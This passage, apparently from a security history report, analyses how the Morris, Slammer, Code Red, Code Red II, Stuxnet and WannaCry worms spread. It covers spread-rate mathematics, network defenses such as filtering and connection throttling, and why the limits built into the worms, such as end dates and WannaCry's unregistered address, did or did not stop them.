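Many sites cut off their mail as soon as they learned that the worm used it. Eichin and Rochlis considered this a serious mistake, because the worm could still get in by other routes, while the people trying to remove it lost their main source of advice. Other sites that received their mail through the disconnected ones lost it too. Disconnecting completely from the network, as MIT's Media Laboratory did, stopped the worm from reaching a site but also cut the site off from repairs sent over the network. Spafford also found that disconnections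 slowed the spread of repairs.

Killing the copies or restarting a machine helped only briefly while the machine's flaws remained open, as Forys found at Utah. Once administrators had the repairs, they made fast progress. *Computer Security* (1989), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, says that university experts removed the worm from most sites within two days. More than three weeks later, Spafford knew of some sites that had still not reconnected to the Internet.

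The worm also led the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to set up a permanent body to coordinate responses, the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. No formal body had existed to do this during the worm, and DARPA created CERT after another break-in at the end of November.

### How many computers it infected

Accounts of the worm often say that it infected 6,000 computers, but this number is based on a guess about MIT. On the evening after the release, two MIT officials told a television crew that the Internet had about 60,000 hosts. They also estimated that the worm had infected 10% of the 2,000 hosts at MIT. Eichin and Rochlis, who were on the MIT team, call the 10% "a pure guess". Reporters applied it to all 60,000 hosts, and some then wrote that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines. The GAO later gave the same number as a maximum, "up to 6,000".

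Even a careful count at MIT would have been a poor guide to other places. Someone at Stanford reported that the worm had reached most of the Unix machines on campus, while Ohio State escaped because the worm could not run on the machines it could find there. *The Morris Worm* (Orman, 2003) estimates that the worm affected at least one computer in 20, which would be about 3,000. Cornell's investigating commission could not confirm the figure of 6,000 and would say only that the total was "surely in the thousands", which is probably as precise as the evidence allows.

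### What Morris intended

*Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* (Meredith, 1989) summarized the Cornell commission's report for the university's newspaper. *a nice summary of the Cornell report* (comer, 1989) is a newsgroup repost of that article with its full list of findings. The commission concluded that Morris probably meant the worm to spread widely but not to destroy data, and it found no evidence that he intended uncontrolled replication. On his lawyer's advice, Morris had declined to be interviewed, so the commission relied on his computer files, telephone records, interviews with people at Cornell and Harvard, and other reports.

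The Cornell report accused Morris of "reckless disregard" for the probable consequences and said he had made only minimal efforts to halt the worm. It also said he clearly should have known the worm would replicate uncontrollably, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Cornell Report Reviews Morris Computer Virus*.

The worm's code supports the view that Morris misjudged its growth. Spafford argued in 1988 that someone indifferent to the number of copies would not have written a presence check. He also thought that Morris had deliberately let surplus copies run for a while to help the worm spread. Morris could have chosen this delay and still misjudged the growth if he didn't work out how many copies it would produce.

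Morris seems to have tested parts of the worm. The Cornell logs record trials of the attack on the mail program from 19 October. He could learn from such trials whether a method of breaking in worked, but most of the faults in the check for existing copies would appear only when many copies were running on busy machines. That would have been hard to test without releasing the worm.

Morris's attempt to limit the copying was no defense in court, because the government did not have to prove that he meant to overload the machines. The statute punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorization and thereby caused a loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued that the government also had to prove he intended the loss, but the Second Circuit held that he needed only to have intended the access. It upheld his conviction and his sentence of three years' probation, 400 hours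 of community service and a fine of $10,050.

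## How did Slammer outrun every human response?

Slammer found its victims by trying random addresses, as Code Red had, but each copy tried them hundreds of times faster. It attacked machines running Microsoft's database program SQL Server 2000 or its smaller desktop version. The worm began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, around midnight in most of the continental United States. It infected more than 90% of vulnerable hosts within ten minutes, long before any network operator blocked its traffic.

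### One packet and no waiting

Code Red had to open a connection before it could send itself to a machine. It sent a short request and waited for an answer. Most random addresses never answered, so most attempts ended only when a timer ran out. Each copy made many attempts in parallel, but an operating system can handle only so many at once. A copy got through about six addresses a second, according to Weaver, Staniford and colleagues, in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a set of slides from 2003. (Sapphire is another name for Slammer.)

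A single packet from Slammer was enough to infect a vulnerable server, without first setting up a connection. The whole worm was 376 bytes, or 404 with the headers needed to send it across the Internet. Code Red was about ten times as large. Each copy of Slammer sent the packet to one address and went straight on to the next.

The speed of a copy therefore depended on how many packets its host's connection could carry. The slides put this at 280 packets a second for a one-megabit-per-second connection and 28,000 for a 100-megabit one. *Inside the Slammer Worm* reports a highest observed rate of 26,000 scans a second, where a scan is one packet sent to one address. The average early in the outbreak was about 4,000.

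That is nearly 700 times Code Red's rate. But Slammer had about a fifth as many hosts it could infect, so each scan was less likely to succeed. On these figures, K, the rate at which one copy infects new hosts early on, was about 140 times as high for Slammer as for Code Red.

### Working out the doubling time

There are 2³² possible addresses, about 4.3 billion. If a copy makes r scans a second and N hosts are vulnerable, then

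K = r·N / 2³² = 4,000 × 75,000 / 4,294,967,296 ≈ 0.07 per second

This is 4.2 new hosts per copy per minute, and it gives a doubling time of ln 2 / 0.07, or about 10 seconds.

The measured doubling time seems to agree well, but it doesn't match the published values of K. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, the first report on the outbreak by Moore, Paxson and colleagues, gives a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, plus or minus one. It also gives K as 7 per minute, which means a doubling time of about 6 seconds. *Inside the Slammer Worm* fits a similar K, 6.7 per minute, to data from DShield, a project that pools intrusion logs from many networks.

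The 8.5 seconds is probably 1/K, since 60/7 is about 8.6. In that time the number of infected hosts grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7, rather than 2. In a 2004 paper excerpted in *The math behind Flash Worms*, four of the same researchers later called the figure a "time constant", the usual name for 1/K. The first report seems to have mislabelled it, and people have repeated the 8.5-second doubling time ever since.

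| Basis | K per minute | Doubling time | From one host to half of 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 scans a second, 75,000 hosts | 4.2 | 9.9 seconds | 2 min 41 s |
| Published doubling time | 4.9 | 8.5 seconds | 2 min 18 s |
| K fitted to the DShield data | 6.7 | 6.2 seconds | 1 min 41 s |

The last column is calculated from the number of doublings. At a constant doubling rate, one infected host becomes 65,536 after 16 doublings and 75,000 after about 16.2. In the spread model, growth slows as uninfected hosts run out, so in the same time the worm has infected only half of the 75,000. At the published 8.5 seconds per doubling, this takes under two and a half minutes.

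The remaining gap between 4.2 and 6.7 suggests that at least one of the inputs is too low. A K of 6.7 per minute would require about 120,000 vulnerable hosts at 4,000 scans a second, or about 6,400 scans a second with 75,000 hosts. A higher host count is plausible because 75,000 is a minimum, but the average scan rate is also approximate.

Code Red's published doubling time of 37 minutes may also confuse 1/K with the doubling time. Six scans a second and 359,000 hosts give a growth rate K of 1.8 per hour, so 1/K is 33 minutes and the doubling time is 23 minutes. Slammer was still more than 100 times as fast.

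### What slowed it down

Slammer had no replication limit, so each copy sent packets until someone disconnected, restarted or switched off its host. Two things restrained it by accident, but only one made much difference.

The worm's own traffic filled the connections it was using. At 4,000 scans a second each, 75,000 copies would have made 300 million scans a second. The measured total leveled out at just over 55 million a second after about three minutes, or about 730 per copy. Where one copy had filled a site's connection, a second copy there added almost nothing to the spread. According to the slides, the first local saturation came less than a minute into the outbreak, and from then on the worm spread more slowly than the model predicted.

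By then it was too late to matter much. At 55 million scans a second, the copies together made as many scans every 78 seconds as there were addresses on the Internet. Random scans hit some addresses repeatedly and miss others, so reaching 90% of addresses takes 2.3 times as long, or about three minutes. This fits the estimate that Slammer had infected 90% of vulnerable hosts within ten minutes. The researchers based that estimate on scanning rates because they could not observe when each host was infected.

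The other accident was a fault in how Slammer picked addresses. It computed each address by multiplying the previous one by a constant, adding a second constant and keeping the remainder after division by 2³². The worm's author got the added constant wrong, so the addresses fell into separate loops. For example, starting from 0 and repeatedly multiplying by 5, adding 2 and keeping the remainder after division by 8 gives 0, 2, 4, 6 and then 0 again. Starting from 1, the same rule gives 1, 7, 5, 3 and then 1 again, without ever reaching the numbers in the first loop.

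Each copy of Slammer was likewise stuck in one loop of addresses and never tried any outside it. But copies started from different numbers, based on how long their hosts had been running, and longer loops captured proportionally more copies, so together the copies tried all addresses about equally often. According to the slides, the bugs "did not limit spread much".

### Why the number of infected hosts is uncertain

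The fault hid the size of the outbreak. The researchers counted infected hosts by watching for their scans in a small part of the address space, about one address in 16,000. A copy making 730 scans a second would hit that part about every 22 seconds, but only if its loop included addresses there. In 30 minutes, the researchers recorded 74,856 infected addresses. They probably caught nearly every copy that scanned the monitored part, but they could not count the rest.

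Other evidence points to a higher total. *1434 traffic* (Weeks, 2003) quotes a message from Johannes Ullrich saying that DShield had logged about 80,000 sources within a day. The fitted growth rate suggests as many as 120,000, if the average of 4,000 scans a second is right. It is safest to say that the total was at least 75,000.

### The damage

Slammer did harm by flooding networks with packets and disabling database servers. It contained no code to destroy or steal data. John Kristoff, then a network operator at DePaul University in Chicago, recalls in APNIC's *Slammer* (2023) that a handful of infected hosts made the university's outside connection essentially unusable. Some routers and switches crashed, probably because they ran out of memory or processing power as each copy contacted thousands of new addresses a second.

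Slammer disrupted services that few people associated with the Internet. Thousands of Bank of America's cash machines could not dispense money, the Taipei Times (2003) reported. Airlines canceled flights, and emergency dispatchers' data-entry terminals failed in Bellevue, Washington. The worm knocked out a network of six hospitals, where doctors went back to paper, according to Berinato's *Patch and Pray*. In Kaspersky's *The decline and fall of Slammer?*, an analyst recalls that Internet service in South Korea failed for a few hours.

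But most of this was temporary. Marcus Sachs, a White House official, told eWeek that the worm had done no lasting damage to infrastructure. A week later, the Taipei Times wrote that the attack "fell short of calamitous".

One of the best-documented cases is the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio. The company's firewall blocked port 1434, which Slammer used. (A port is a number in each packet that identifies which program on the receiving machine the packet is for.) But the worm got in through a consultant's separate line into the company's network, which bypassed the firewall. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC (2003), says that a display of safety data was unavailable for four hours and 50 minutes, and the plant's process computer for more than six hours. The systems that controlled and protected the plant kept working.

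Slammer existed only in a host's memory, so shutting down the infected server removed it. The plant's staff kept the server off the network until they had installed Microsoft's patch. Patching before reconnecting mattered because, when the worm was scanning at full speed, an unpatched server on the open Internet would have received another copy within 78 seconds on average.

### A patch that came early and filters that came late

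Microsoft (2002) announced the flaw and published a patch on 24 July 2002, six months before the worm appeared. A later Microsoft bulletin says another patch, released that autumn, also protected against the worm. If administrators had installed either patch on every vulnerable machine, Slammer would have had nothing to infect.

Machines were left unpatched for various reasons. The engineers responsible for Davis-Besse's plant computers did not know about the patch. Frank Clark, who ran computing for the six hospitals, told Berinato that it was safer to wait until the vendor had tested its urgent fixes together. He had some grounds for caution. Kristoff says in *Remembering SQL Slammer* that the first patch caused problems on some working systems and that Microsoft issued and withdrew others. Bank of America did try to patch its machines, but its spokeswoman said in American Banker's *B of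 A* that either the patch had not worked or the bank had missed some servers.

Operators did better at limiting the traffic once the outbreak had begun. *Inside the Slammer Worm* says that many sites began blocking packets for port 1434 within an hour, though the slides date the first substantial response to two or three hours after the start. Herbert (2003) was still urging administrators to block the port in *MS SQL WORM IS DESTROYING INTERNET BLOCK PORT 1434!*, posted at 09:44 UTC, more than four hours into the outbreak. He added that operators' mailing lists were already full of reports.

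Blocking the port relieved the networks but prevented almost no infections, because the worm had already reached nearly every vulnerable host it could. This report still counts the blocking as containment, since the remaining copies could do less harm.

Slammer was unusually easy to block because its packets were easy to recognize and few important services needed port 1434. If it had used the port for web traffic, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm. Its heavy traffic also made it easy to notice. Moore and his co-authors thought that if it had spread for only ten minutes and then stopped, people would have needed hours or days just to identify the attack.

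### How fast would a defense have to be?

Researchers had expected a worm like this. In 2002 Stuart Staniford, Vern Paxson and Nicholas Weaver, who all later joined the team that measured Slammer, argued that a worm could infect most vulnerable machines within minutes, perhaps by starting from a list of suitable targets. Slammer reached that speed by random guessing alone, and the slides report no sign of a target list.

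Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, a 2003 paper based on data from Code Red, asked how quickly an automatic defense would have to react. They simulated 360,000 vulnerable hosts and a worm that made ten scans a second. In the most favorable version, every uninfected host took part in the defense. They compared two methods:

- With blacklisting, the defense learns the address of each infected host after a fixed reaction time, and everyone then ignores packets from that address.
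- With content filtering, the defense learns to recognize the worm itself after the same reaction time, and everyone then blocks all its packets, whichever host sends them.

Each simulation ran at least 100 times, and a defense counted as fully effective if it kept infections to 1% of hosts after 24 hours in 95% of runs. To meet that standard, blacklisting had to react within 20 minutes and content filtering within two hours.

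The 20-minute limit comes from the threshold in the spread model. If blacklisting takes a time R to block each copy, the copy infects about K·R hosts first, and the outbreak shrinks only if K·R is below one. At ten scans a second among 360,000 hosts, K is about 0.05 per minute, so R must be less than 20 minutes. Content filtering allows more time because it stops all copies at once, including undetected ones, so it only has to start before the number of copies grows too large.

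The table adds estimates for Slammer, using the same model with 4,000 scans a second and 75,000 hosts.

| Worm | Share of hosts infected | Time to react with blacklisting | Time to react with content filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 scans a second, like Code Red | At most 1% | 20 minutes | 2 hours |
| 100 scans a second | At most 10% | 3 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Slammer (estimated) | At most 10% | About 14 seconds | About 2 minutes |

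With the higher K fitted to the DShield data, the two minutes would shrink to under 90 seconds. The slides give the time available as "30 seconds to 1 minute". No group of people could notice a new worm, work out how to recognize it and reconfigure routers around the world in that time.

Even an instant reaction may fail if the defense doesn't cover the whole Internet. *Internet Quarantine* also simulated filtering by only some of the organizations that run the Internet's networks. The 100 best-connected networks could together block about 99% of the paths between vulnerable hosts. But a worm making 100 scans a second still spread along the open paths and infected at least 18% of hosts within a day, however quickly the filters reacted. Filtering by half of all customer networks, more than 5,000 of them, did worse than filtering by those 100.

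The same gap would have been more serious for Slammer. If 1% of paths had stayed open and been spread evenly, K would have fallen from 250 per hour to 2.5, still higher than Code Red's.

Flash worms, which start with a list of vulnerable machines, could in theory spread faster than Slammer. "The Top Speed of Flash Worms" (2004) simulated one that infected 95% of a million hosts in about half a second. Since no defense could react in time, the paper suggested that the best hope was to keep such lists away from attackers.

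### Limiting each host's connections

Another approach is to restrict every host in advance, which requires no warning of a particular worm. Williamson proposed this in *Throttling Viruses* in 2002. Normal computers mostly contact machines they have contacted recently, whereas a scanning worm contacts new ones as fast as it can. A program on each host can therefore slow connections to new machines without disturbing most users.

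Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, built such a program at Hewlett-Packard's research laboratory. It worked as follows:

1. The program keeps a list of up to five machines that the host has contacted recently. Connections to these go through at once.
2. If the list is full, a connection to any other machine joins a queue.
3. Once a second, the program releases the connection at the front of the queue.
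4. If 100 connections are waiting, the program blocks all further ones, because the host is almost certainly infected.

The program stopped the 2001 worm Nimda in a quarter of a second, after the worm had made one connection. A version designed for packets like Slammer's stopped Slammer in 0.02 seconds. At the listed rate of 850 packets a second, the queue should have taken about 0.12 seconds to fill, so the packets may have come in bursts. An artificial worm that attempted only 20 connections a second lasted about five seconds and made five connections.

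But the program stops a worm from leaving a host, not from entering it, so each installation mostly protects other machines. Twycross and Williamson released Nimda on a network of 16 machines and measured how far it spread. Without the program, it reached all 16 in just over 20 minutes. Installing the program on a quarter or half of the machines did not slow it. With three quarters protected, the worm reached only about half the machines in that time, and with all of them protected it did not spread at all.

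Stopping Slammer would have required the program on nearly every vulnerable host. Suppose that protected hosts send no scans and that K falls in proportion to the share of hosts left unprotected. If three quarters of vulnerable hosts had the program, the doubling time would rise from 10 seconds to 40, and the worm would still infect 90% of hosts in about 13 minutes. If owners removed infected hosts after three hours on average, the outbreak would shrink from the start only if fewer than one in 750 vulnerable hosts lacked the program.

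False alarms did not seem to be a serious obstacle. The program mistook none of the legitimate traffic recorded on the company's network for a worm, and the researchers who used it reported no loss of performance. These were early results from the program's designers, on one company's network.

After Slammer, Kristoff put a cruder limit into regular use at DePaul, restricting each 100-megabit campus connection to 10 megabits per second of outgoing traffic of the type Slammer used. An infected host could still have sent about 2,800 scans a second, not far below the worm's early average, so the limit would have done little to slow the worm's spread across the Internet. But it made infected machines easy to identify and kept a few of them from cutting off the whole university.

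### How long Slammer lasted

Administrators had patched most systems by the Monday after the outbreak, according to the Taipei Times, but traffic to Slammer's port continued for years. *Take Back Wednesday?* (Ullrich, 2016) reports that DShield saw 20,000 to 30,000 sources a day in 2003 and 2004. In NANOG's *Blocking port udp/tcp 1433/1434* (2005), a discussion among North American network operators, one operator wrote in May 2005 that whenever he briefly lifted his filters to update them, he almost always received attacks on the database ports, often from Slammer. *Cyber Security Awareness Month Activity* (Liston, 2010) reports 153 sources in one day at a single site.

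The worm could survive with so few hosts because each one scanned so fast. Kaspersky detected 711 machines sending Slammer's packets on 8 March 2011. At the early average of 4,000 scans a second each, they would have hit any given address about every 25 minutes. At the slower rate of 730, it would have taken a little over two hours. If an owner restarted an infected server without patching it or blocking the port, the server would probably have caught the worm again the same day.

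Then most of the traffic disappeared within a few days, and nobody has established why. Shortt (2011), in *Port 1434*, gives DShield's daily counts. They fell from 60,921 reports on 8 March to 1,411 on 11 March, while the number of sources fell from 140 to 49. Kaspersky found that the number of machines under attack dropped from more than 200,000 a day to about 15,000. It considered three explanations:

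- The earthquake in Japan came on 11 March, after the decline had begun, and Japan had accounted for little of the traffic.
- Microsoft released patches at about the same time, but none of them concerned SQL Server.
- A large Internet provider might have started blocking the port, but the traffic fell in several countries that had no provider in common.

Much of the drop in traffic may have come from a few very active machines going offline while most infected hosts kept running. A reader of Shortt's post reported that one address had produced two thirds of the Slammer traffic at his site just before the decline. But losing a few machines doesn't explain why the number of sources also fell by more than half.

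Slammer seemed to return in 2016. Check Point's *sql slammer comeback* reported a large increase in attempted attacks between 28 November and 4 December, aimed at 172 countries. Ullrich saw only about 50 sources a day at the time, and could not tell whether they were infected machines or researchers scanning the port.

The strongest evidence that the worm has died out comes from Kristoff, who recorded traffic at about 300 systems across the Internet for several weeks before its twentieth anniversary in 2023 and received no Slammer packets. A single copy making 4,000 scans a second would hit one of 300 addresses about once an hour, or about every 14 hours on a one-megabit connection. Copies could still be running on private networks or behind filters, many of which operators have left in place since 2003. In February 2026, another operator wrote on the same mailing list, NANOG (2026), that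 Slammer was still spreading. Kristoff replied that he thought it was dead and asked for any evidence to the contrary.

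## Have other limits written into worms worked?

Some other limits have worked, at least in part. An end date stopped Code Red II in October 2001, and a test for particular equipment restricted Stuxnet's sabotage to the kind of plant it was written for. Several others worked as written but restricted something other than the worm's total spread. The code that stopped most copies of WannaCry may not have been meant as a limit.

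### Code Red's monthly calendar

Code Red's behavior depended on the date on its host's clock. From the 1st to the 19th of each month, a copy tried to infect other machines. From the 20th to the 28th, it stopped spreading and flooded the White House website with traffic. For the rest of the month, it did nothing.

In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown tracked the worm by recording its probes to unused addresses. The version behind the main outbreak appeared at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July 2001, 14 hours before its spreading phase ended at midnight UTC. Most of the 359,000 hosts it infected stopped probing in the hour before midnight, so the clocks on most hosts must have been close to correct.

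The stop came too late to save many machines, because the worm had already reached most of the hosts it could. The stop mainly helped by giving administrators 12 days to install a patch, but most did not install it in that time. Moore and colleagues tested samples of the infected machines and found that the share with the patch rose by about 1.5 percentage points a day, reaching 32% by the time the worm returned.

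The attack on the White House website failed for a different reason. SpaceDaily reported that the site's webmaster had changed its numeric address, and the worm's copies had only the old one.

On 1 August the worm began to spread again, and by midnight it had infected about 275,000 hosts. A few machines with wrong clocks had probably kept it going. For example, if a host's clock showed 10 July on 25 July, its copy of the worm was still in the spreading phase. Most of the machines infected this way had correct clocks, so the new copies did not spread further. On 1 August the date on correct clocks also fell in the spreading phase, so nearly every new copy could pass the worm on.

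The spread model gives a rough estimate of how few such machines were needed. New infections peak when half the vulnerable hosts have the worm, at a rate of K·N/4. On 1 August the peak came about 15 hours after midnight, at nearly 30,000 new hosts an hour. With N at 275,000, K is about 0.43 per hour. To reach the halfway point in 15 hours, the worm needed roughly 400 active copies at the start of the day, or about one for every 900 hosts infected in July. Scan counts from one site suggest a K of about 0.7, which would reduce the number needed to fewer than ten. So the second outbreak could have happened even if the date limit had stopped 99.9% of copies. Someone might also have released the worm again, but that isn't needed to explain its return.

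Code Red came back in later months as well. Its calendar limit could not end the worm, because the rule allowed a new round of spreading every month.

### Code Red II's end date

Code Red II appeared on 4 August 2001. It used the same flaw as Code Red but was otherwise unrelated. A new copy first checked whether the machine already had the worm. If not, it installed a backdoor that gave outsiders full control, waited a day, restarted the machine and began to spread. Its author had programmed it to shut down on 1 October 2001, and it died out on that date.

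The end date relied on the same kind of clocks as Code Red's calendar. Some of those clocks must have been wrong in October too, but the worm did not survive on them, probably because a copy did not pass its host's wrong clock on to the copies it made. Suppose one vulnerable host in 100 had a clock that was months slow. A copy on such a host could keep infecting other machines after 1 October, but 99 out of 100 new copies would read a correct date and quit. K would fall to a hundredth of its earlier value, and removals could then outpace new infections.

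A limit that stops 99 of every 100 copies is far less effective if the copies that escape it produce others that also escape. From 20 to 31 July, Code Red's surviving copies had the same handicap as Code Red II's, but they only had to last 12 days until it ended on 1 August.

The end date did not undo the harm Code Red II had done in the two months before it. Researchers think Nimda, a worm released in September 2001, got into some machines through the backdoors Code Red II had left open.

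### Stuxnet's limits on spreading

Stuxnet was a worm written to sabotage uranium enrichment at Natanz in Iran. It targeted controllers, small industrial computers that run machinery. Engineers program these from Windows computers that often have no network connection, so the worm spread on USB drives as well as over local networks.

In its dossier of February 2011, the security company Symantec describes several replication limits:

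- Once an infected USB drive had infected three computers, the worm deleted itself from the drive.
- A copy put itself on new drives only during the first 21 days after it had infected its host.
- Before installing itself, a copy checked whether the computer was already infected, and whether a marker was present that told it to stay away.
- A copy would not install itself or infect USB drives after 24 June 2012.

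Even so, by 29 September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected hosts, some 60% of them in Iran. The count covered only machines that could contact the worm's command servers, so the real total was probably higher.

The cap of three did not prevent this because it applied to each drive, not to the worm as a whole. Symantec traced 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones, at five organizations with a presence in Iran. Suppose that each infected computer passed the worm to a single drive, which then infected three more computers. Starting from ten computers, the total after eight generations would be

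10 × (1 + 3 + 3² + … + 3⁸) = 98,410

If every generation took the full 21 days, this would take less than six months. In practice, people do not plug suitable drives into computers so regularly, but an infected computer can also infect more than one drive. The worm also spread by routes that the cap did not cover, including shared folders, flaws in Windows services, database servers and the project files that engineers exchanged. It moved by these routes from the first organizations to their business partners, and the 12,000 infections included computers from 1,800 network domains.

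The limits may still have slowed the worm. In the samples that Symantec recovered, an infected computer usually infected only one other. Symantec attributed this partly to the cap, but more to the small number of samples it had.

Kaspersky's *The Day The Stuxnet Died* identified 24 June 2012 as the day Stuxnet stopped infecting USB drives. This was two years after researchers discovered the worm and nearly two years after Microsoft repaired the flaw that let it spread from those drives. In Lemos's *Stuxnet Includes Expiration Date to Halt Spread of Malware* (2012), a Kaspersky researcher said the worm's authors had chosen the date as "the end date of the mission", though he did not consider the worm dead. One network route had a later stop date, 1 January 2030. This should have made no difference, because a copy that arrived by that route would still have checked the 2012 date before installing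 itself. The conclusion that Stuxnet stopped spreading is based on its code, and a measured fall in infections would be stronger evidence.

An earlier version of Stuxnet had much tighter limits. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, describes a program that someone submitted to a malware-scanning service in November 2007. It could spread only in project files for Siemens's Step 7 software, which engineers use to program the controllers, and its stop date was 4 July 2009. The worm's developers built a new version with more ways of spreading on 22 June 2009, 12 days before the old one expired. McDonald and colleagues took this change as a sign that version 0.5 had not fully achieved its purpose. An end date on one version of a worm does not prevent its operators from releasing another.

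### Stuxnet's limit on damage

Stuxnet's sabotage code had a separate and far stricter test. It acted only on a particular model of Siemens controller with a particular communications module. The controller had to be connected to at least 33 frequency converters (devices that set the speed of motors) made by either of two companies, and the converters had to be running between 807 and 1,210 hertz. Symantec calculated that the worm then monitored them for about 13 days before it began to interfere.

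An ordinary office computer could catch Stuxnet and pass it on, but the sabotage code would do nothing there. Before acting, the code checked details of the equipment that each copy could examine directly, so it needed no outside message or count of other copies. Few plants other than the intended one were likely to match every detail.

The worm's authors may have been more willing to let it spread widely because they had strictly limited the damage it could do. Symantec thought they might have regarded the infections elsewhere as "collateral damage" necessary to reach a computer with no network connection. But the test covered only the sabotage code. Until someone redirected the command servers' addresses, the worm's operators could use those servers to send any other program to infected computers, though Symantec did not see them send any. Victims also had to clean their infected machines,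 even if they owned no centrifuges.

### WannaCry's unregistered web address

WannaCry began spreading on 12 May 2017. It entered Windows computers through a flaw in their file-sharing service, encrypted the owners' files and demanded $300 in Bitcoin. The UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) says it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries.

Each copy first tried to contact a web address that nobody had registered. It quit if it got an answer, and otherwise went on to encrypt files and infect other machines.

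MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) is a first-hand account by Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security company Kryptos Logic. He came home from lunch at about 2:30 p.m., roughly five and a half hours after the worm started to spread. He obtained a sample, saw it try to reach the unregistered address and registered the address himself. He did this routinely, having registered several thousand addresses used by malicious programs in the previous year so that infected machines would contact his company's sinkhole and the company could locate them.

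Hutchins did not know that he had stopped the worm. A colleague who read the code that evening told him, wrongly, that registering the address had caused the encryption. Hutchins then ran the sample with the address reachable, and nothing happened. When he made the address unreachable and ran it again, the worm encrypted his test files.

The registration did not affect copies that were already running, because a copy contacted the address only when it started. Those copies could keep attacking other machines, but each new copy that got an answer quit before it could encrypt anything or spread. The worm therefore stopped growing wherever the address was reachable.

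The effect showed in England's health service. Of the 37 NHS trusts (organizations that run hospitals and other services) that lost access to devices, 32 were in two regions. NHS England believes the worm hit these regions early, before the address was registered. The National Audit Office reports that between 15 May and mid-September, health officials identified another 92 organizations that had contacted the address. Some of those contacts may have come from security staff, but the others probably came from computers that the worm had entered and then left alone.

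### What the address was for

Hutchins came to think that the address in WannaCry was a badly designed defense against researchers, although many people call it a "kill switch", which implies that its creators put it there to stop the worm if it got out of hand. Analysts often run malicious programs in a sandbox, an isolated test system that may answer every request a program sends to the Internet. If a program got an answer from an address that does not exist, it could detect the sandbox and quit before the analysts learned much. According to Hutchins, another malicious program, Necurs, used a similar test. WannaCry checked only one fixed address, so registering it made every copy behave as if it were in a sandbox.

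Mackenzie also considers this the more likely explanation in *WannaCry Aftershock*, a 2019 report from the security company Sophos. But in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*, Grooten (2017) finds neither account satisfactory. Researchers routinely register such addresses, so WannaCry's authors should have expected someone to register this one soon. That would have made it useless as a sandbox test and let someone else decide when to stop the worm.

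Grooten's objection is fair, but it assumes the authors were careful. One careless decision is enough for the sandbox explanation. The kill-switch explanation requires the same carelessness, and there is no sign that the authors tried to use the switch during the hours when only they knew about it. The code fits both explanations, and the question will probably stay open unless one of the authors answers it.

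### Networks that could not receive the signal

WannaCry quit only if it got an answer from the web address it contacted. If a network problem prevented one, the copy kept running as though nobody had registered the address. Administrators normally block addresses that malicious programs contact, but blocking this one let the worm run. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes security warnings, told them not to block it. Get Safe Online's *Ransomware WannaCry guidance for enterprise administrators* gave the same advice and explained that any server on the local network could supply the answer.

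Some networks that had not blocked the address were exposed too. Many organizations let computers reach the web only through a proxy, an intermediate server that passes on requests. Stevens (2017), in *Quickpost*, tested a sample on such a network and found that it could not use the proxy, so it got no answer from the address and infected the host.

The signal also depended on one set of servers staying online. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017), a post published two weeks after the outbreak, describes repeated attempts to flood the servers with traffic, some of them from a Mirai botnet. If the servers had failed in the first 48 hours, new copies could have started spreading again. Kryptos Logic kept the servers running with help from several large Internet firms.

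WannaCry had a second limit, which had much less effect. A copy stopped looking for new machines after 24 hours, but it started again whenever its host restarted. Kryptos Logic assumed that computers restarted one to three times a day, so few copies would have reached the limit. The limit could also mislead defenders, because a host that stayed on stopped scanning while still infected. Kryptos Logic (2018) warned administrators not to assume they were safe just because their logs showed no contact with the address for 30 days.

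### How many infections the address prevented

In the first two weeks, the sinkhole recorded about 727,000 IP addresses that probably belonged to victims. This is a poor count of machines because many computers can share one address, and one computer can use several in turn. The second effect can be large. Moore and colleagues saw two million addresses spreading Code Red over two weeks in August 2001, but no more than 143,000 in any ten minutes.

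Kryptos Logic has given different estimates of the damage done before the registration. In its May 2017 post, it referred to a few hundred thousand disrupted systems. It later testified to a committee of the US House of Representatives that one to two million systems may have been affected.

Copies of the worm continued to contact the address for years. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017), the second post with that title, published in December, reported about 900 million contacts since the outbreak and at least 100 million a month. A copy contacted the address when it first ran on a machine or when the machine restarted, and Kryptos Logic thought in May that most contacts came from new infections. If so, other copies were still spreading, presumably from machines that had been unable to reach the address. The company also found that organizations were setting up new machines with old versions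 of Windows that lacked the patch, which added to the number of vulnerable machines.

### Versions that ignored the signal

The stop signal worked only on copies that checked for it, and people began altering WannaCry within two days. *WannaCry new variants detected* (Suiche, 2017) describes two new versions found on 14 May. One used a different web address, which Suiche registered, and about 10,000 machines soon contacted it. The other had no working stop signal, but the part that encrypted files was damaged, so it could only spread. Check Point's *WannaCry* (2017) reports a third address, which the company registered by the following day. Kryptos Logic saw very little spread from the versions with new addresses.

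The damaged version lasted much longer. Between October and December 2018, Sophos's software blocked WannaCry 5.1 million times on customers' computers. Mackenzie found 12,481 different versions of the worm's file in these detections, and the original accounted for only 40 of the detections. He examined 2,725 of the files, which made up nearly 98% of the detections. All of them ignored or bypassed the stop signal and had a damaged encryption component. The most common file was the damaged version from 14 May 2017.

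The damaged version outlasted the others because it neither quit nor drew attention to itself. The original quit wherever it could reach the address. A version that ignored the address but still encrypted files would have alerted the owners, who would have removed it. In August 2019 Sophos recorded another 4.3 million detections, though part of the increase may reflect a change in its number of customers.

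These findings cast some doubt on the figures for prevented attacks. Mackenzie quotes Jamie Hankins, who helped to register the address, as saying that it prevented about 60 million encryptions in June 2019 alone. In about half of the altered files, someone had removed or changed the address. Many of the others seem to have contacted the address but ignored the response. The sinkhole would have counted those copies as stopped, although they were still spreading and could not have encrypted anything anyway.

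The altered versions may also have protected some machines from the original. According to Mackenzie, WannaCry skipped computers that already had any version of it. But Kryptos Logic concluded from the code that the worm attacked vulnerable machines whether or not they were infected.

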